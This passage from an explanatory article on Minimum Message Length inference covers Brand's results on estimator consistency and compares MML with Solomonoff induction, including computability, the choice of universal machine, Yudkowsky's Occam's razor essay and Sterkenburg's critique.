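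This conclusion is weaker than the one for the Wallace–Freeman formula, because it lets the choice of code vary with the data. In any single code, the best variance to state for a cell exceeds the cell's average s² by the average squared rounding error in the weights. If the rounding error in each weight has variance σ²/J, matching the error in its mean reading as in the single-measurement example, the stated variance is J/(J − 1) times the average s², which is the consistent value. Brand's theorem does not exclude this for a code fixed in advance. He listed the consistency of strict MML under Wallace's prior as unknown, and noted that nobody had proved strict MML consistent beyond a few simple one-parameter problems where maximum likelihood is also consistent.

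MML's supporters had claimed much more. In 1997, Dowe and Wallace were looking for further problems in which MML "remains consistent (as we know it will)". They reasoned that because MML codes are optimal, MML should converge as closely as possible on any underlying model. Dowe, Gardner and Oppy argued similarly in 2007 that the shortest encoding must be consistent and efficient. This reasoning has a gap, because strict MML minimises message length averaged over the prior, but consistency requires convergence for every possible true value. Dowe also conjectured that only MML and closely related Bayesian methods are both consistent in problems like Neyman–Scott and invariant, meaning that their estimates do not depend on the scale used for the parameters. Maximum likelihood is also invariant, so the conjecture distinguishes MML from it only by consistency.

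Brand and Hendrey (2019), in *A taxonomy of estimator consistency on discrete estimation problems*, tested the claim on problems where the possible hypotheses and observations can be listed one by one. No estimator is consistent for every such problem, because the data may never distinguish the hypotheses. Choosing the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability is consistent whenever any method is. Maximum likelihood is consistent for a narrower class of problems, which they describe as having distinctive likelihoods. Strict MML is inconsistent for a problem in that class, so its general guarantee of consistency is weaker than maximum likelihood's.

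That counterexample disproves the conjecture for strict MML in discrete problems, but it does not show that failures are common. The framework also allows observations to depend on each other in any way, which makes universal guarantees harder to obtain. The result has little effect on everyday MML practice because, for discrete hypotheses, MML researchers normally choose the one with the highest posterior probability, the method that performed best.

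Brand (2024), in *An Axiomatisation of Error Intolerant Estimation*, justified the Wallace–Freeman estimator without using codes or approximations. He considered high-stakes decisions and scientific inference, where an investigator wants to be right and gains little from being nearly right. For discrete hypotheses, his conditions select the one with the highest posterior probability. For continuous parameters, the choice depends on a loss function, which assigns a penalty to each possible error.

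Brand then proposed four axioms for a reasonable loss function, one of which requires that the loss not depend on how the investigator represents the observations. Together with some smoothness conditions, the axioms lead to a single estimator, the Wallace–Freeman estimate.

Roughly, the investigator chooses the value most likely to be right to within a very small loss. Under the axioms, the loss from a small error grows in proportion to the Fisher information F, so the range of values within that loss has a size proportional to 1/√|F|. Multiplying this size by the posterior density gives the probability that the true value lies in the range. The Wallace–Freeman estimate maximises this probability. Many standard loss functions satisfy the axioms, and they all give the same estimate.

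The derivation supports the estimator even for someone with no interest in message lengths, if they accept such a strong aversion to error. Someone who would rather keep the average squared error small has no reason to accept it. The axioms also do not specify the prior, so they do not prevent the failure under the scale-free prior. Dowe helped Brand with the 2016 manuscript but does not appear to have published a reply to it.

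## Solomonoff induction and the use of MML in rationalist and AI safety writing

In the problems so far, the investigator supplied a limited set of hypotheses. Solomonoff's theory of prediction includes every hypothesis that a computer program can express.

### Solomonoff's predictor

The theory uses a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can imitate any other computer if it gets the right program. The machine reads a stream of bits and prints another stream as it goes, and it cannot erase what it has printed. Suppose that the input comes from tossing a fair coin. Any particular string of L bits then has a probability of 2^−L. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, defines the probability of the data x as the chance that this random input makes the machine print a sequence starting with x:

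Q(x) = Σ 2^−|p|.

The sum runs over the inputs p that produce x, and |p| is the length of p in bits. To avoid double counting, the sum leaves out any input that extends a shorter one that already produces x. The probability that the next bit is b is then Q(xb)/Q(x), where xb is x followed by b.

Shorter inputs have more weight, but many long ones can outweigh a short one. Suppose that one 10-bit input prints the data followed by a 0, that eight 12-bit inputs print the data followed by a 1, and that all other inputs have negligible weight. The 10-bit input has weight 2^−10, and the eight longer ones have a combined weight of 2^−9. The predictor therefore gives the next bit a two-thirds chance of being 1, even though the shortest input prints a 0 next.

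Solomonoff proved in 1978 that these predictions converge on the true probabilities whenever a computable process generates the data. Over an unlimited series of predictions, the total expected error is at most −log₂ W bits, where W is the weight that the machine gives to the true process. If W is 2^−100, the predictor loses at most 100 bits in total compared with someone who knew the process from the start.

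### MML on the same machine

In his 2005 book, Wallace described how to state an MML explanation as input to a universal machine. The first part of the input, the assertion, prints nothing but reprograms the machine to behave like a more specialised one. The reprogrammed machine then decodes the rest of the input, the detail, into the data.

For a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, the assertion could be a program that decodes a code with short codewords for long runs of heads. The detail would be the actual tosses written in that code. Someone who thought the coin was fair would send a different decoder and a longer encoding of the same tosses.

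Solomonoff's definition doesn't require this division. A program can mix general patterns with particular facts so thoroughly that no part can be identified as the theory. Such a program still contributes to the prediction, but it would not count as an explanation in Wallace's sense.

### Predicting and explaining

Wallace distinguished Solomonoff's method, which averages over all models to predict, from MML, which provisionally selects one model to explain the data. He argued that only MML performs induction, which he understood as reasoning from particular observations to a general theory. Averaging over all programs combines the prior with the data to give a probability for the next observation, without selecting a general theory.

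Marcus Hutter, who built a theory of ideal artificial intelligence on Solomonoff's predictor, uses the word "induction" differently from Wallace. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, he describes it as "the process of predicting the future from the past", then refines this to finding rules in past data and using them to guess what comes next. The choice of word doesn't affect either theory, but the theories have different purposes. A geologist who wants to know how many kinds of sediment an oil well contains needs one classification, and a weighted average of every possible classification would not answer the question.

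The methods can give different predictions even in a simple case. Suppose a treatment has succeeded in all ten trials and the prior on its success rate is uniform. The Bayesian average below works the same way as Solomonoff's, but over success rates instead of programs.

| Method | Chance that the next trial succeeds | Chance that the next ten all succeed | Bits needed to encode a failure in the next trial |
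|---|---|---|---|
| Strict MML | 1 | 1 | Infinite |
| Wallace–Freeman estimate | 0.955 | 0.63 | 4.46 |
| Bayesian average | 0.917 (11/12) | 0.52 | 3.58 |

The strict MML estimate is a bad basis for betting because it assigns failure zero probability. It is less absurd as a provisional account of the ten trials, because a failure in the eleventh would lead to a new message with a different estimate. The Wallace–Freeman estimate is much safer to bet on. If the uniform prior is right, encoding the next trial with the Wallace–Freeman estimate takes only 0.02 bits more on average than encoding it with the Bayesian average.

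Wallace conceded that averaging and choosing a single model often agree in practice. This happens when one hypothesis has nearly all the posterior probability, because the average is then almost the same as that hypothesis's prediction. In the earlier two-coin example, the biased coin had a posterior probability of 0.82, so averaging gives the next toss a 0.83 chance of heads, while choosing the biased coin gives 0.9. More tosses would normally close the gap.

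### Yudkowsky's comparison

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who founded the rationalist forum LessWrong, discussed both methods in his 2007 essay *Occam's Razor*. He argued that "a witch did it" is a bad explanation, even though the sentence is short, because words such as "witch" are labels for complicated ideas that the listener already has. A program that simulated Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism would be far shorter than one that simulated an angry thunder god, although the god is easier to describe in conversation.

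Yudkowsky introduced Solomonoff induction as a way of measuring this complexity, and wrote that MML is "nearly equivalent" to it if the codes are programs for a universal machine. A footnote explains the word "nearly": MML chooses the shortest program, whereas Solomonoff induction adds up all of them. The LessWrong wiki page *Occam's Razor*, by Ruby and other editors, goes further and calls Solomonoff induction "the ultimate case of minimum message length", in which the code can describe every computable hypothesis. That page mentions MML only in passing, while Yudkowsky gives it a few paragraphs.

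Yudkowsky's best use of MML doesn't need a universal machine. If someone tells a friend about the sequence 0101010101 and says a witch produced it, the message must still give the whole sequence, so mentioning the witch only makes it longer. A reader replied that a witch might be more likely to produce a regular sequence than a random one. Yudkowsky answered that the message would then contain the claim about the witch, a program for the pattern and the encoded data, and that the sender could shorten it by leaving out the witch. Wallace and Georgeff applied the same test to explanations.

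He also considered a program that stores the outcome of six coin tosses. It gives those tosses 64 times the probability that a fair-coin model does, but storing them takes six bits, which exactly cancels the gain. In MML terms, six bits have moved from the detail to the assertion.

### How near is "nearly equivalent"?

Yudkowsky prefers a version of Solomonoff induction in which each program assigns probabilities to the data instead of printing the data. A program of length L that gives the data a probability f contributes 2^−L × f to the data's total probability. This equals 2^−M, where M is the length of a two-part message with L bits for the assertion and −log₂ f bits for the detail. Solomonoff induction adds up these contributions for all programs, while MML picks the program with the largest contribution.

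Solomonoff induction and MML are therefore closely related, and the two-part format makes little difference to prediction. Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter proved in 2013 that averaging over probabilistic hypotheses and feeding random bits to a universal machine produce the same class of predictors. Whether a method adds up the weighted probabilities from all the hypotheses or picks a single hypothesis matters more. The total is always at least as large as its largest term, so a code based on this weighted average is never longer than the best two-part message. In the two-coin example, it takes 7.72 bits, compared with 8.01 for the message that names the biased coin.

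No general result guarantees that the difference between the two methods is small. In the earlier case of one short program and eight longer ones, they favoured opposite predictions. Sterkenburg (2026) also notes in *Solomonoff induction* that the length of the shortest program does not match Solomonoff's probability even up to a constant number of bits. Calling the methods "nearly equivalent" is fair when one program dominates, but misleading when many programs have similar weight.

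The wiki's wording is less accurate, because extending MML to every computable hypothesis leads to Wallace's two-part input, which still selects one theory. Solomonoff induction is better described as the extreme case of Bayesian averaging.

### Computability

Solomonoff's predictor cannot be computed. Hilary Putnam published the basic argument in 1963, as a criticism of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a universal logic of induction. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by repeatedly choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of one half or less. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor never learns to predict it. Solomonoff's predictor learns to predict every computable sequence, so it cannot be computable.

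A computer can approximate the predictions of Solomonoff induction, and the approximations converge to the right values. But Sterkenburg explains that the user never knows how close an approximation is, and a later one may be worse than an earlier one. Any computable rule for when to stop and issue a prediction gives a computable predictor, and by Putnam's argument, every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence.

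Finding the shortest two-part input on a universal machine is also impossible in general, because a shorter candidate that is still running might eventually print the data. But this seems less damaging to MML, because an investigator who has found two working messages can decode both and compare their lengths exactly, without knowing whether a shorter one exists. The shorter of the messages found is the best explanation so far, which is all scientists usually have.

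In ordinary use, MML avoids the problem by restricting the hypotheses, but its calculations then do not cover every computable pattern. Solomonoff's convergence theorem applies to an average over all programs, so it gives no guarantee to someone who uses MML to choose between straight lines and curves.

### The choice of machine

A program's length depends on the machine that runs it. Yudkowsky replies that any universal machine can imitate any other if it first reads an interpreter, a program that translates instructions from one language to another. The interpreter has a fixed length, so changing machines lengthens the shortest description of anything by at most a constant. Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently discovered this result, called the invariance theorem, in the 1960s.

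The constant can be large. Wallace estimated that switching from the programming language C to Fortran could change lengths by about 1,000 bits. Adding the same amount to every theory's length would not change their ranking, but a language may suit one theory much better than another. A relative shift of 1,000 bits changes the odds between two theories by a factor of about 10^301. By comparison, Wallace and Georgeff's one-line theory beat the two-line theory by 3.8 bits.

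Enough data will overcome any fixed shift, though the amount needed may be large. If a coin really lands heads nine times in ten, each toss gives the correct hypothesis an average advantage of 0.53 bits over the fair-coin hypothesis, so overcoming a 1,000-bit shift takes about 1,900 tosses. If the true chance of heads is 0.55, it takes about 138,000. The constant also has no upper limit, because someone can design a universal machine that gives a very short code to any chosen theory, however strange.

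Several of Yudkowsky's readers raised the same problem in terms of human language. One argued that the Norse had good reason to prefer descriptions in their own language because it reflected useful knowledge about their surroundings. They already knew that angry people existed, so any account of their world had to include minds. On this view, the thunder god was a reasonable guess that later investigation refuted, and its complexity on a Turing machine was irrelevant. Another reader pointed out that a program for the god would be much longer because it would have to describe a god who wanted lightning to behave exactly as Maxwell's equations predict.

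Both points are good, and MML can accommodate them. If sender and receiver already share a description of human anger, a message about lightning can refer to it briefly. The description must still shorten the record of when and where lightning strikes, and "Thor was angry" does not do that unless something else indicates when Thor gets angry. The objection therefore weakens Yudkowsky's claim about the god's complexity but not his argument about the witch.

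Choosing a machine amounts to choosing a prior. Wallace noted this in 2005, and Sterkenburg argues that the 2013 theorem makes the correspondence exact, since each universal machine corresponds to a computable prior over the hypotheses and vice versa. Solomonoff long regarded the dependence on a machine as a serious flaw and looked for an objective choice. In later writings he accepted the choice as a subjective but unavoidable way to include prior information. Accepting a subjective choice was a smaller concession for MML's users, who had always had to state a prior.

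Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, showed that the usual replies to these two problems conflict. Supporters answer the computability problem by proposing computable approximations, and the machine-choice problem by saying that different machines eventually lead to the same predictions. But computable approximations based on different machines do not always converge, so a supporter who relies on them can no longer argue that the choice of machine will stop mattering.

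### Does this justify Occam's razor?

Solomonoff proved that his predictor, which gives more weight to data with short descriptions, converges on the truth whenever the data come from a computable process. This result can look like a proof that simpler theories are more likely to be true, because a preference for simplicity seems to lead to the truth in nearly every case.

In 2016 Sterkenburg argued that the proof assumes what it needs to establish. By the 2013 theorem, Solomonoff's predictors are exactly the Bayesian averages over all effective hypotheses, using any effective prior that rules none of them out. A hypothesis or prior is effective if a computer can approximate its probabilities from below. Every Bayesian average of this kind converges if one of its hypotheses is true. So the proof shows only that a predictor which assumes the data come from an effective process will succeed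 if they do. The preference for short programs plays no part in the convergence.

Suppose a short program has weight 2^−10 and a very long one has weight 2^−1000. If we swap the two weights, the predictor still converges whichever program is true. It learns the long program faster than before, losing at most 10 bits instead of 1,000, and learns the short one more slowly. The original weights are better only if the short program is more likely to be true, and Occam's razor was supposed to be our reason for believing that.

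Any prior over infinitely many programs must favour simplicity in one weak sense. At most a thousand programs can have a probability of 0.001 or more, because the probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. Beyond some length, every program must therefore be less probable than that, and the same holds for any other threshold. But that length can be arbitrarily large, so a prior could still make programs of a million bits more probable than programs of ten bits. This preference therefore gives no reason to choose the simpler of two theories that scientists actually have.

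Sterkenburg wrote that this criticism has no direct bearing on MDL, because computability has no fundamental role there. The same reason applies to ordinary MML. Wallace's case for simplicity rested mostly on the length of the code needed to state parameters, which does not require a universal machine. But anyone who defends MML by appealing to Solomonoff's theorem faces the problem Sterkenburg identified.

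Machine-learning researchers still find the connection suggestive. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2023) found that neural networks with random parameter values compute simple functions far more often than complex ones, with complexity measured by a standard compression algorithm. They noted a qualitative similarity to Solomonoff induction, but discussed Sterkenburg's objection and considered the philosophical question still open.

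Sterkenburg replied in 2026 that the finding was interesting but linking it to a universal prior added little. For any computable prediction method, one can choose a universal machine and a limit on computing time that make the method count as an approximation to Solomonoff's. He thought it more useful to ask which kinds of data suit these networks' particular bias. The experiment is not direct evidence for MML, because it concerns how probable each function is before training, not whether to select one by total message length.
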